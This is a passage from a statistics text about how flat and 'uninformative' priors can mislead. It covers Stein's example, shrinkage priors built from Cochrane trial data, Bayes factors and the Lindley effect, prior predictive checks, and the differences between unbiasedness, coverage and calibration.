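Even when the data measure every parameter reasonably well, a flat prior can give a badly wrong posterior for a function of the parameters. The standard example comes from Charles Stein. Suppose we measure 100 unknown quantities θ₁, …, θ₁₀₀ once each, with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and give each a flat prior. If yᵢ is the measurement of θᵢ, the posterior for θᵢ is N(yᵢ, 1). Each posterior is sound on its own, because its central 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated measurements.

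Now we want the sum of squares, Q = Σθᵢ². Suppose that all the true values are zero, so that Q is zero too.

1. Each yᵢ is pure noise with an average square of 1, so Σyᵢ² is near 100.
2. The average square of a normal variable is its squared mean plus its variance, so the posterior mean of θᵢ² is yᵢ² + 1.
3. The posterior mean of Q is therefore Σyᵢ² + 100, or about 200.
4. The posterior variance of Q is 2(100 + 2Σyᵢ²), or about 600, so its standard deviation is about 24.5.

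The true value of zero is eight posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean. The flat-prior answer counts the noise twice, because noise raises Σyᵢ² above Q by 100 on average and the posterior then adds another 100 for the remaining uncertainty. An unbiased estimator, whose average over repeated data sets equals the true value, subtracts 100 from Σyᵢ². The flat-prior answer is therefore 200 too high on average whatever the true values are, but this error matters less as the true values grow.

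| Size of each true value | True Q | Typical posterior mean | Typical posterior standard deviation | Error in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 24 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,100 | 65 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,200 | 201 | 1.0 |

*Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) takes the case in the second row from a 1973 paper by Bradley Efron. In this case, Σyᵢ² is 200 and the unbiased estimate is 100, with a standard deviation of about 25, but a very wide normal prior gives a posterior mean of 300.

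The cause is the same as in the cube factory, where a prior flat in volume pushed the estimated edge upward. A flat prior on 100 quantities gives equal weight to equal volumes of a 100-dimensional space, and almost all the volume lies far from the origin. The implied prior density of Q is proportional to Q⁴⁹, so a value of 200 has about 560 trillion times the density of a value of 100. The data counteract this very strongly, but not completely. Measuring more quantities does not help. If m quantities are all truly zero, the error is about 0.8√m posterior standard deviations, which is below one for a single quantity and grows with m.

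Suppose an education researcher studies 100 schools that try a tutoring programme. The programme has no effect in any of them, and each school's estimate has a standard error of 4 points. With a flat prior for each school's effect, the posterior mean of the average squared effect is about 32. A researcher who accepted this figure would report that the programme typically changes scores by 5 to 6 points, up in some schools and down in others, and would probably start looking for the reasons.

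Replacing the flat priors with narrower ones still leaves an implied claim about the total. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*, consider a regression whose coefficients all have independent N(0, 1) priors. Each prior seems modest, but with 100 coefficients, the square root of the sum of their squares has a 95% probability of lying between 8.6 and 11.4. The analyst has therefore nearly fixed the overall size of the coefficients before seeing any data. That is fine if the analyst believes it, but checking the priors one coefficient at a time would not reveal it.

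The sum of squares Q depends on all the parameters together, so a remedy has to act on them together. *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) shows that the reference prior for the length √Q pulls the individual means toward zero and works well both for the length and for each mean. The James–Stein estimator and hierarchical models also pull the means toward a common value. In Efron's example, giving the spread of the θᵢ its own diffuse prior brings the posterior mean of Q close to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

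### Estimates about as large as their standard error

A flat prior can mislead even when there is one parameter and no doubt about the scale. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Yao and Gelman (2020) take an estimate exactly one standard error above zero. Most researchers would call this weak evidence, since the usual 95% interval runs from about one standard error below zero to three above. Under a flat prior, however, the posterior is N(s, s²), where s is the standard error, and the probability that the effect is positive is 0.84. Anyone who believed this probability should be willing to bet on a positive effect at odds of five to one. Yao and Gelman think Bayesians who regularly made such bets would have gone broke many years ago. For an estimate two standard errors above zero, the flat prior gives a probability of 0.977, which they round to 39 in 40 and also consider much too strong.

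Their argument depends on how large effects usually are. Researchers commonly design a study to be just big enough to detect the effect they hope for, so true effects tend to be about as large as standard errors. The hopes are often optimistic, so many effects are smaller. A prior such as N(0, s²) may therefore be more reasonable than a flat one. For a N(0, t²) prior, the normal posterior from the first section gives

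P(θ > 0 | y) = Φ( (y/s) · t/√(t² + s²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Prior for the effect | P(θ > 0), estimate of one standard error | P(θ > 0), estimate of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, (s/2)²) | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| N(0, s²) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| N(0, (2s)²) | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| N(0, (10s)²) | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Flat | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Replacing the flat prior with a proper but very wide one does not help, as the fourth row shows. If effects really follow N(0, s²), a gambler could stake 5 to win 1 on a positive effect whenever the estimate is one standard error above zero. The gambler would win 76% of the time and lose an average of 0.44 per bet.

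An estimate of s can come from a true effect of zero with an error of +s, or from a true effect of 2s with an error of −s. Both effects have the same likelihood, so a flat prior leaves them equally probable. But if effects follow N(0, s²), an effect near zero is about seven times as common as one near 2s, so most estimates of this size overstate the true effect.

To illustrate the problem, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt use a published paper that claimed that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more girls than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the difference gives a probability of 99.2% that attractive parents in the general population are more likely to have girls. A flat prior on the log-odds scale gives the same result, because the proportions are close to one half.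 This probability is too high because the share of girls among births is very stable, at about 48.5%, and differs by about half a percentage point or less between groups such as younger and older mothers.

With a N(0, 0.5²) prior, in percentage points, the estimated difference falls from 8 points to 0.2, and the probability that it is positive falls to 64%. With the N(0, 0.1²) prior that Gelman and colleagues consider fully informed, the estimate is 0.007 points and the probability is 53%, so we learn almost nothing from the survey. The flat prior hides the fact that a sample of three thousand people, which would be large for measuring a difference of 5 points or more, is far too small for measuring one that is certainly below 1 point.

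### Which cases the coverage refers to

Defenders of the flat prior can reply that its intervals have exact coverage. The interval within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate contains the true effect in 95% of repeated studies, whatever that effect is, so its coverage doesn't depend on any prior belief about effect sizes. Similarly, the true effect, again whatever its size, exceeds the estimate minus one standard error in 84% of repeated studies.

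This guarantee averages over all the estimates that a given effect could produce. It does not apply to the subset of studies whose estimate equals one standard error, the only studies for which the statement reduces to "the effect is positive". Suppose effects follow N(0, s²) and we sort the studies by their estimates. The usual 95% interval then contains the true effect in 99% of the studies with an estimate of zero, 98% of those with an estimate of one standard error, 91% at two and only 74% at three. The average over all studies is still 95%.

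A posterior from the N(0, s²) prior is right for each group of estimates only across a population of studies whose effects follow that prior. If we apply it repeatedly to one large fixed effect, its intervals will miss most of the time. So each side can make a true claim about long-run frequencies. *Understanding p values* (2024) likewise describes the rival readings of a P value as averages over different sets of cases, and accepts both as valid. A doctor who has just read a trial with an estimate two standard errors from zero cares about trials with similar results. That favours the posterior, if the population of effects can be described.

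Selective reporting further weakens the defence of the flat prior. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, point out that the flat prior for a location parameter loses its valid frequentist interpretation if analysts report only certain results. For example, if the true effect is one standard error and journals publish only estimates above 1.96 standard errors, the published 95% intervals contain the true effect only 85% of the time. Rasines and Young would change the prior to allow for the selection. An older view, which they attribute to Philip Dawid, is that a Bayesian need not adjust for selection, and that a bad answer in such cases shows that the prior was poor.

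### Priors estimated from thousands of trials

One can estimate the population from earlier studies. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, keeps a database with the results of more than 20,000 randomized trials. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) divide each trial's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value. The z-value equals the true effect divided by the standard error, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio, plus independent normal noise with a variance of 1. Because the distribution of the noise is known, one can remove it from the distribution of z-values to recover the distribution of the signal-to-noise ratio.

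*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) derives a prior from 23,551 trials by fitting a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero to their z-values and subtracting 1 from each variance.

| Share of trials | Standard deviation of z-value | Standard deviation of signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
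| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

With this prior, an estimate one standard error from zero has the right sign with probability 0.76, and an estimate two standard errors away has the right sign with probability 0.93. Yao and Gelman's N(0, s²) prior gives almost the same values, so their guess about typical effects fits medical trials well. The median trial has only a 13% chance of reaching statistical significance given its true effect, although researchers usually choose a sample size that aims for 80% or 90%. According to the 2020 paper, this does not mean that the researchers calculated wrongly, because they calculate for an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments do not have one.

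The 2023 paper also calculates what a given P value implies about a typical trial. Under a flat prior, the probability that the estimate has the right sign is one minus half the two-sided P value, so the two are easy to compare.

| P value | Right sign, flat prior | Right sign, Cochrane prior | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Median ratio of estimated to true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
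| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.95–0.975 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.975–0.995 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.56 |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.9975–0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.35 |

For P values between 0.01 and 0.05, the risk that the estimated effect has the wrong sign is between 0.5% and 2.5% under a flat prior, but 5% based on the Cochrane data. Errors in the size of the effect are a bigger problem than errors in its sign. Half of these trials overestimate the effect by at least 56%, and a quarter by at least 181%. Overestimation is also severe among trials that did not reach significance, so selecting significant results is not its only cause.

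These figures apply to trials that are exchangeable with those in the database, which van Zwet and colleagues take to mean that we have no prior reason to expect a trial's statistical properties to differ from those of a randomly chosen one. This is a strong condition, and the results depend considerably on the comparison group. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error of estimates*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) estimate one prior from 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials and another from 86 replications of psychology studies. For an estimate at the edge of significance, the phase 3 prior gives a 3% probability of a wrong sign and divides the estimate by 1.15, while the psychology prior gives 9% and divides it by 1.7. The flat prior gives 2.5% and leaves the estimate unchanged, which is nearly right for large, expensive drug trials but quite wrong for psychology.

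van Zwet and Gelman also make a point about the word "uninformative". If we drop one of the criteria for including studies, we put less information into the prior, but the prior need not become wider. It becomes narrower if most of the added studies have small effects. The width of a prior is therefore a poor guide to how much information it contains.

The approach requires a fair sample of studies, which journals do not provide. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) analyse 326,060 z-values that earlier researchers had derived from abstracts in the medical database MEDLINE. Values just above 1.96 are far more common in this dataset than values just below. The analysis uses only z-values with an absolute value of at least 2.1, assuming that above that threshold the chance of publication no longer depends on the result,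 and infers the rest of the distribution from the shape of the tail.

Chen and colleagues apply the method to a 2019 trial in which hospital patients treated to remove the bacterium MRSA had a hazard of infection 0.70 times that of patients who received only education. The z-value was −2.22. On the same scale, the estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is between −1.49 and −1.39, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.8. An identical new trial would have only a 31% to 33% chance of finding a significant effect in the same direction. The probability that the treatment helps is at least 91%, compared with 98.7% under a flat prior. They report ranges because even a sample of this size leaves uncertainty about the part of the distribution that journals do not publish.

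*Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) assumes uniform priors for random sampling and reports that the observed frequencies of replication, in Cochrane trials and in the psychology replications, matched what this assumption implies. This is hard to reconcile with the results above. For P values between 0.01 and 0.05, a flat prior implies a probability between 50% and 67% that an exact repetition will be significant in the same direction, while the estimate from the Cochrane prior is 37%. The 37% comes from the fitted distribution, not from repeated trials, so it depends on the assumption that small signal-to-noise ratios are more common than large ones, which seems very plausible for medicine. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that a further prior about the particular treatment can change the probability.

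### Comparing a model with an effect to one without

So far the wide prior has made effects look larger or more certain than they are, but it does the opposite when the question is whether there is any effect at all.

The usual Bayesian tool for this question is the Bayes factor. For each model, the analyst averages the likelihood over the prior to get the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigned beforehand to the data that occurred. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. Let one model fix the effect at zero and let the other give it a N(0, t²) prior. Under the first, the estimate y follows N(0, s²), and under the second it follows N(0, s² + t²). With z = y/s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

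√(1 + t²/s²) · exp( −(z²/2) · t²/(t² + s²) ).

The table shows what happens for an estimate of two standard errors. The third column assumes that the analyst initially considers the two models equally probable.

| Prior standard deviation t | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of no effect | Posterior mean if there is an effect | P(θ > 0) if there is an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.52 | 0.34 | 1.00 s | 0.92 |
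| 10 s | 1.4 | 0.58 | 1.98 s | 0.98 |
| 100 s | 13.5 | 0.93 | 2.00 s | 0.98 |

From the second row to the third, the posterior under the model that has an effect hardly changes, so the choice between the two priors barely matters for estimating the effect. But the Bayes factor rises almost tenfold. Statisticians call this the Bartlett–Lindley effect, after Maurice Bartlett and Dennis Lindley, who both wrote about it in 1957.

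A probability density must integrate to one, so a prior with a standard deviation of 100 s spreads its predictions over a range hundreds of standard errors wide and leaves little density near any one estimate. For an estimate two standard errors from zero, the density is 0.054 under the model without an effect and 0.004 under the wide alternative. Making the prior ten times wider again divides the alternative's density by about ten, so an analyst can make the evidence for "no effect" as strong as they like by widening the prior.

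An exactly flat prior makes the Bayes factor meaningless. The arbitrary constant in an improper prior cancels in Bayes' theorem, but it appears in only one of the two marginal likelihoods in a Bayes factor, so the analyst could get any answer by changing it. Sosa and colleagues noted this exception to the rule that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

Lindley's version of the problem keeps the prior fixed and increases the amount of data. For example, the effect of a tutoring programme might have a N(0, 8²) prior and an estimate that is always two standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 4 points, the Bayes factor for no effect is 0.45, which slightly favours an effect. With 2,500 times as many pupils, the standard error is 0.08 points, the estimate is 0.16 points and the Bayes factor is 13.5 in favour of no effect. A conventional test gives a P value of 0.046 both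 times. The Bayesian answer is sensible if the analyst thinks a working programme would change scores by about 8 points, because 0.16 is much closer to zero than to 8, but not if the 8 was a default.

For an estimate two standard errors from zero, the formula gives the smallest Bayes factor for no effect, 0.45, when t is √3 times the standard error. No normal prior centred on zero can therefore give odds of more than about 2.2 to 1 against "no effect". The flat prior's probability of 0.977 amounts to odds of about 43 to 1 that the effect is positive, but this assumes that the effect is not exactly zero, and readers easily confuse the two sets of odds.

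Yao and Gelman accept Bayes factors when the models are truly distinct possibilities, such as whether or not a suspect was at the scene of a crime. They object to using them to choose between regressions with and without a given coefficient. In their example, the coefficient is expected to be around 1 in size. Changing its prior standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the Bayes factor by about 100 while barely changing the estimated coefficient. Other statisticians have proposed conventional priors for such comparisons, but Yao and Gelman are not convinced because these priors don't describe any real population of effects. They prefer to combine models according to how well each one, once fitted, predicts new data. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt think an analyst who wants a Bayes factor must be willing to defend every detail of the prior, including details that don't affect the estimates.

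### Simulating from the prior

An analyst can see all of these problems before any data arrive by examining what the prior implies. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt propose asking, "could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" To answer this using prior predictive simulation, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, calculates the derived quantities of interest, simulates a data set from each draw and compares the results with what is already known about the subject.

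If an analyst simulates many trials of ten patients from the N(0, 100²) prior on the log-odds, either all the patients recover or none do in 97.7% of the trials, which anyone who has worked with patients will recognize as wrong. With a flat prior on the success rate, this happens in 2 of 11 trials, or 18%. For the 100 schools, a N(0, 40²) prior on each effect gives nearly every simulated set of schools a typical effect of between 34 and 45 points, up or down, which is far beyond what tutoring could do. For the difference in the share of girls, a seemingly cautious prior standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives a 92% probability to a difference of more than 1 point. With the prior standard deviation of 100 standard errors that gave a Bayes factor of 13.5, only 2.4% of simulated estimates fall within three standard errors of zero.

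An exactly flat prior on the whole line cannot be sampled, because its total mass is infinite. To run a simulation, the analyst has to replace it with a proper prior and choose its width, and the simulation then shows the consequences of that choice.

The check requires some knowledge of what is plausible, so it can't help an analyst who knows nothing about the subject. It also covers only the quantities the analyst thinks to simulate. For example, a prior that gives sensible success rates for single patients might still give absurd differences between hospitals. Newman and colleagues instead start from the distribution they want for the success rate and derive the priors on the coefficients from it, but they still have to choose which quantity to start from.

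Choosing a prior after seeing the estimate can also distort the posterior. Gelman and colleagues describe an analyst who gets an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, decides that 0.3 makes a lot of sense, and centres the prior there. That uses the same data twice and overstates the evidence. An analyst who thinks 0.3 is too large and centres the prior on −0.3 to correct it makes a similar mistake. Simulating from the prior requires only the design of the study, such as the number of patients and the likely standard error, so the analyst can settle on a prior before the first result comes in.

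## Uninformative, unbiased and calibrated are different properties

A single measurement with normal error makes the flat prior look neutral in every sense. For the tutoring programme, it leaves the estimate unchanged, its posterior mean averages out to the true effect over repeated studies, and its 95% intervals have exact coverage. This makes it easy to treat "uninformative", "unbiased" and "calibrated" as synonyms, but they cover four separate properties:

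- Little influence: the posterior stays close to what the data alone suggest.
- Unbiasedness: for any fixed true value, the posterior mean averages to that value over repeated data sets.
- Correct coverage: for any fixed true value, 95% intervals contain it in 95% of repeated data sets.
- Calibration: across a population of cases whose true values follow the prior, statements given probability x turn out true a fraction x of the time.

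The flat prior for the tutoring programme has the first three properties but lacks the fourth, because no population of programmes has effects spread evenly over the whole number line. In most other problems, a prior can have some of the first three without the others.

### One trial under three priors

Suppose a treatment has a true success rate of 0.1 and a trial includes ten patients. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the posterior mean after y successes is (y + a)/(10 + 2a). Since y averages 1, the posterior mean averages (1 + a)/(10 + 2a).

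| | Uniform (a = 1) | Jeffreys (a = 1/2) | Haldane (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary patients added by the prior | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average posterior mean | 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Trials whose central 95% interval contains 0.1 | 93% | 99% | 64% |
| Population in which the posterior is calibrated | Rates evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Rates that follow Beta(1/2, 1/2) | None |

The Haldane prior gives no proper posterior when nobody recovers, which happens in 35% of these trials. Its estimate is unbiased only because the table counts it as 0 in those trials. The table also counts their intervals as misses. Without those trials, the average estimate is 0.154, and 98% of the intervals contain the true rate.

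Which prior has the least influence depends on how we summarize the posterior. According to lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, the posterior mean equals the observed rate only under the Haldane prior. Under the uniform prior, the most probable value equals the observed rate. Under a Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior, the posterior median nearly equals it. After one success in ten trials, for example, the median is 0.101 and the observed rate is 0.1.

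For a single parameter, yet another prior, Jeffreys's, comes closest to giving correct coverage, as Welch and Peers showed in 1963. *On probability matching priors* (Staicu and Reid, 2008) defines a matching prior as one whose posterior quantiles agree with confidence limits to a second order of approximation. In smooth problems, the coverage error of a one-sided limit then shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size, instead of 1/√n. For ten waiting times between events that occur at an unknown constant rate, Jeffreys's prior gives limits with exactly 95% coverage, while a prior flat in the rate gives 97% for the upper limit and 90% for the lower one. But a trial of ten patients has only eleven possible results, so coverage jumps as the true rate changes, which is why Jeffreys's prior reaches 99% in the table.

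Good coverage for each parameter can carry over to a quantity calculated from them. Berger describes a psychiatrist who wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. That probability depends on how common the disease is and how often the test is positive in sick and in healthy people. Berger put Jeffreys's prior on each of these three rates, drew 10,000 sets of rates from the posteriors and calculated the probability from each set. In simulations with samples of 20 for each rate and true rates of 50%, 90% and 10%, the 95% interval missed on one side 2.8% of the time and on the other 2.4%. The standard log-odds method missed 0.04% and 4.4% of the time. But Berger's procedure fails badly for the sum of squares of a hundred means, so good coverage for each parameter does not guarantee good coverage for functions of many parameters.

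Coverage is measured at each true rate separately, while calibration is averaged over a population of true rates. If true rates are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the uniform prior's 95% intervals contain them exactly 95% of the time. But the intervals never contain a true rate below 0.0023, because the lowest one, after ten failures in ten trials, starts at that value.

Calibration and unbiasedness conflict in a similar way. In the same population, the treatments that succeed in exactly one of ten patients have an average true rate of 0.167, so the unbiased estimate of 0.1 is too low for them. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 instead, that average is 0.109, and the uniform prior's estimate of 0.167 is much too high.

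### Why a proper prior gives a biased posterior mean

No proper prior makes the posterior mean unbiased unless the data determine the true value exactly. Let T be the posterior mean of θ, let E denote an average over both the prior and the data, and assume the averages below are finite.

1. For fixed data, T is a constant and the average of θ is T, so the average of Tθ is T². Averaging over the data gives E[Tθ] = E[T²].
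2. If T is unbiased, then for fixed θ the average of T is θ, so the average of Tθ is θ². Averaging over the prior gives E[Tθ] = E[θ²].
3. The average squared error is E[(T − θ)²] = E[T²] − 2E[Tθ] + E[θ²] = (E[T²] − E[Tθ]) + (E[θ²] − E[Tθ]) = 0.

An estimate T that was both a posterior mean and unbiased would have to equal the true value θ every time, because posterior means vary no more than the true values do and unbiased estimates vary at least as much. For example, if true rates are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and each trial has ten patients, the true rates have a variance of 0.083, the posterior means 0.069, and the observed rates, which are unbiased, 0.100.

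MIT's lecture notes *Bayes estimation* (2003) prove the result assuming only that the average squared error is finite. Bickel and Blackwell's *A Note on Bayes Estimates* extends it to many other measures of error. Noorbaloochi and Meeden's *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (2015) shows how much bias is required. The posterior mean's average squared error equals θ times the shortfall, averaged over the prior, where the shortfall is θ minus the average estimate at that θ. With the uniform prior and ten patients, the shortfall is (2θ − 1)/12, so θ times the shortfall averages 1/72, which is also the average squared error. An analyst with a fixed proper prior can therefore reduce this bias only by collecting more informative data.

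The proof does not cover improper priors, because the averages it uses may not exist. With a flat prior on the whole line, E[θ²] is infinite, so step 3 subtracts infinity from infinity. Consonni and Veronese examine what unbiasedness implies in that case in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*. Bayesian estimates are normally biased, and some biased estimators have a smaller total error than the unbiased one.

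Unbiasedness also depends on the scale. The observed rate is unbiased for θ, but its square is not unbiased for θ², the chance that two patients both recover. When θ is 0.1 and the trial has ten patients, θ² is 0.01 and the squared observed rate averages 0.019. The posterior mean of θ² under the Haldane prior, again counted as 0 when nobody recovers, averages 0.026. The estimator y(y − 1)/90 is unbiased for θ², but it gives 0 after one recovery among ten patients. MIT's notes make the same point with two patients. If one recovers, the unbiased estimate of θ² is 0, even though θ must then be above zero.

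### Priors that remove most of the bias

If exact unbiasedness is out of reach, one can still look for the prior that comes closest in large samples. Hartigan (1965), in *The Asymptotically Unbiased Prior Distribution*, found it. For squared error, it is proportional to the Fisher information I(θ), whereas Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root. Two recent papers, Sakai, Matsuda and Kubokawa (2024), in *Priors for Second-Order Unbiased Bayes Estimators*, and Miyata and Yanagimoto (2024), in *Priors for Reducing Asymptotic Bias of the Posterior Mean*, derive the result again and extend it to data such as regressions, whose observations do not all follow the same distribution. For one parameter and a prior density p(θ), the bias of the posterior mean is approximately

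(1/(n·I(θ))) · d/dθ [log p(θ) − log I(θ)],

where I(θ) is the information in one observation and the remaining error shrinks faster than 1/n. The bracket is constant when p(θ) is proportional to I(θ), and the leading bias then disappears.

For a success rate, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1−θ)), so the prior proportional to it is Haldane's. The formula gives a bias of (1 − 2θ)/n for the uniform prior and half that for Jeffreys's. In the trial of ten patients, these biases are 0.08 and 0.04, close to the exact values of 0.067 and 0.036.

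The one-parameter result requires independent observations from the same smooth model and a true value strictly inside the parameter's range. The maximum-likelihood estimate must approach the true value at the usual rate of 1/√n, and the leftover terms must also shrink on average. Miyata and Yanagimoto also require that every outcome be possible under every parameter value, which excludes the bus example, where the longest possible wait is unknown. They further require that some fixed number of initial observations be certain to give a proper posterior. Read literally, this excludes the Haldane prior, because the treatment might fail for all of the first patients.

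With several parameters, the prior must satisfy one equation per parameter, and the equations may have no common solution. Sakai and colleagues give a test for whether one exists. In many standard models, including logistic regression, the solution is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which is the square of Jeffreys's prior. For normal data in groups with a common variance σ², the solution is 1/σ⁴ as a density for σ², however many groups there are. In the earlier example of n blood samples, each measured twice, this prior gives a posterior mean of S/n for the error variance, where S is the sum of squared deviations. This estimate is exactly unbiased, while Jeffreys's extended rule gave about half the true variance.

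The unbiased prior still depends on the scale of the parameter. Sakai and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of σ needs a prior density of 1/σ² for σ, whereas an unbiased estimate of σ² needs 1/σ³ for σ. They also point out that Jeffreys's prior gives intervals with better coverage, while its square gives less biased means. The two priors coincide when I(θ) is constant, as it is for the tutoring estimate with its normal error.

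The practical gain from a bias-reducing prior can be small. Miyata and Yanagimoto simulated 1,000 logistic regressions with 30 observations and three coefficients, the largest of which was −1.25. The average posterior mean of that coefficient was −2.13 under the bias-reducing prior, −2.16 under a flat prior and −2.18 under Jeffreys's. They consider the performance good, but the differences are smaller than each average's standard error of about 0.07, and nearly all the bias remains. A formula for the leading term in a large sample is a poor guide to the bias with 30 binary observations.

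### Can a distribution express ignorance?

A prior can have one of these properties without describing anyone's ignorance, as Liu argues of the flat prior for a normal mean.

Jaynes thought such a description was possible and necessary. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his last book, he called translating prior information into a unique prior the unfinished half of probability theory. He compared complete ignorance to zero in arithmetic. Arithmetic would be severely limited without zero, and a theory of inference likewise needs a starting point to which information can be added.

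The comparison with zero breaks down because adding zero to a number changes nothing, and no prior has that property on every scale. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the likelihood, so the counterpart of zero would be a constant density, which leaves the shape of the likelihood unchanged. But whether a density is constant depends on the scale, and a success rate has at least three candidate priors for representing ignorance.

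Norton objects that a prior can express partial ignorance at best, because the probabilities of a full set of alternatives must add up to one. If we divide the range of a success rate into ten equal intervals, the uniform prior gives each a probability of 0.1. It then gives a probability of 0.9 to the rate lying outside any given interval, which is a definite opinion.

Berger's case for objective priors is largely practical. He argues that scientists come to statistics largely for objective validation, that people untrained in eliciting beliefs can use these methods, and that experts' limited time is better spent on building the model. An analyst can also run an objective analysis first to see whether the choice of prior matters, or use it to check a prior elicited from experts.

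Objective methods give up some coherence. Suppose we see one measurement x of θ, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Almost any objective method gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below x. An opponent who bets on "θ is below x" only when x is positive wins more than half of those bets whatever θ is. The opponent wins all of them if θ is zero or less, 59% if θ is 1, and 51% if θ is 2. Berger replies that coherence in betting is too strong a requirement for communicating information, and that subjective analysis isn't coherent in practice either. An expert who spends three hours answering questions about all five parameters of a model will almost certainly imply a different prior for one of them than if all three hours had been spent on that parameter.

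Berger does not extend this defence to improvised defaults, such as a constant prior cut off at a large bound or a prior that an analyst adjusts until the answer looks nice. These priors can work well, but nobody has established how they perform in general.

In *Lost Causes in Statistics II*, Wasserman rejects noninformative priors, calling them "the perpetual motion machines of statistics". He argues that a prior represents information, so it cannot represent the lack of it. He regards correct coverage as a fairly precise definition of "noninformative", but asks why anyone who wants correct coverage should use a prior when confidence intervals already provide it. The diagnosis example partly addresses this question, since the intervals from Jeffreys's priors had more accurate coverage than the classical ones and were shorter on average. This supports using such priors to construct intervals,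 but does not show that they express ignorance. Wasserman also concedes that in very large models it may be impossible to formulate a meaningful informative prior.

### Sets of priors

If one distribution is too definite, we could use many. The statistician Peter Walley proposed representing weak knowledge by a set of priors and reporting the range of answers that they give. For a success rate, take every Beta(st, s(1−t)) prior, where t is the prior mean and can be anything between 0 and 1, and s is the number of imaginary patients the prior is worth. After y successes in n trials, the posterior mean is

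(y + st)/(n + s), which ranges from y/(n + s) to (y + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, the range of posterior means narrows from 0–1 before the trial to 7/12–9/12, or 0.58–0.75, after 7 successes in 10. With 700 successes in 1,000, it is 0.699–0.701. After ten failures it is 0–0.17, while the Haldane prior gives no posterior mean. The posterior means from the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors fall within the range whenever they exist.

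Such a set also solves the problem of the unseen book cover. Suppose 7 of the first 10 books from a shelf are red. A uniform prior gives the next book a 0.67 probability of being red if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 0.57 if there are four colours. Walley's set, which extends to any number of colours, gives a probability between 0.58 and 0.75 with s = 2, however finely we divide the colours other than red.

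This set of priors is also somewhat informative. Before any patient is treated, every prior in the set with s = 2 gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two patients will have the same outcome. The value of s is a convention, and s = 1 would narrow the range after 7 successes in 10 to 0.64–0.73.

Dropping the limit on s removes these assumptions, but then no amount of data can narrow the range of posterior means. The set would include priors with as much weight as data from a billion patients, some with a mean of 0.01 and others with a mean of 0.99. After 7 successes in 10 patients, or 700,000 in a million, the posterior means would still cover everything between 0 and 1. To learn anything from the data, we have to exclude priors that the data can barely move, and that exclusion is itself an assumption.

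Berger finds the foundational arguments for sets of priors compelling but says the approach has not caught on. Sets that are easy to work with tend to give ranges too wide for practical use, and removing the unreasonable priors makes the calculations difficult.

### Possibility instead of probability

In *Possibilistic inferential models*, Martin (2025) starts from complete ignorance and does not state his conclusions as probabilities. The prior probability of any claim about the unknown quantity is specified only as "between 0 and 1", unless the claim is certain or impossible. He calls describing ignorance by a probability distribution an impossible task.

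His main argument is the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues published in 2019. It applies to any method that turns data into a probability density for the unknown quantity, with any prior or none. For any probability threshold and any frequency, both below 100%, there is a false hypothesis to which the method will assign a probability above the threshold at least that often across repeated datasets.

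With a standard error of 4, the flat prior gives a posterior probability of at least 0.96 to the claim that the tutoring programme changes scores by more than 0.2 points in either direction. This holds whatever the estimate is, because the range from −0.2 to 0.2 is so narrow compared with the standard error. If the programme does nothing, the claim is false, but its posterior probability will still be at least 0.96 in every study.

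A Bayesian can reply that the theorem concerns the worst case, while a prior is meant to give calibration over a population. If effects vary continuously across programmes, very few are within 0.2 points of zero, so the claim is nearly always true. An analyst who suspects that many programmes do nothing should give zero its own positive probability, and the theorem then no longer applies to the example. This reply works only if we know something about the population, and Martin's argument concerns the case where we don't. He also denies that the size of a hypothesis should matter, since a narrow hypothesis can be true and a broad one false.

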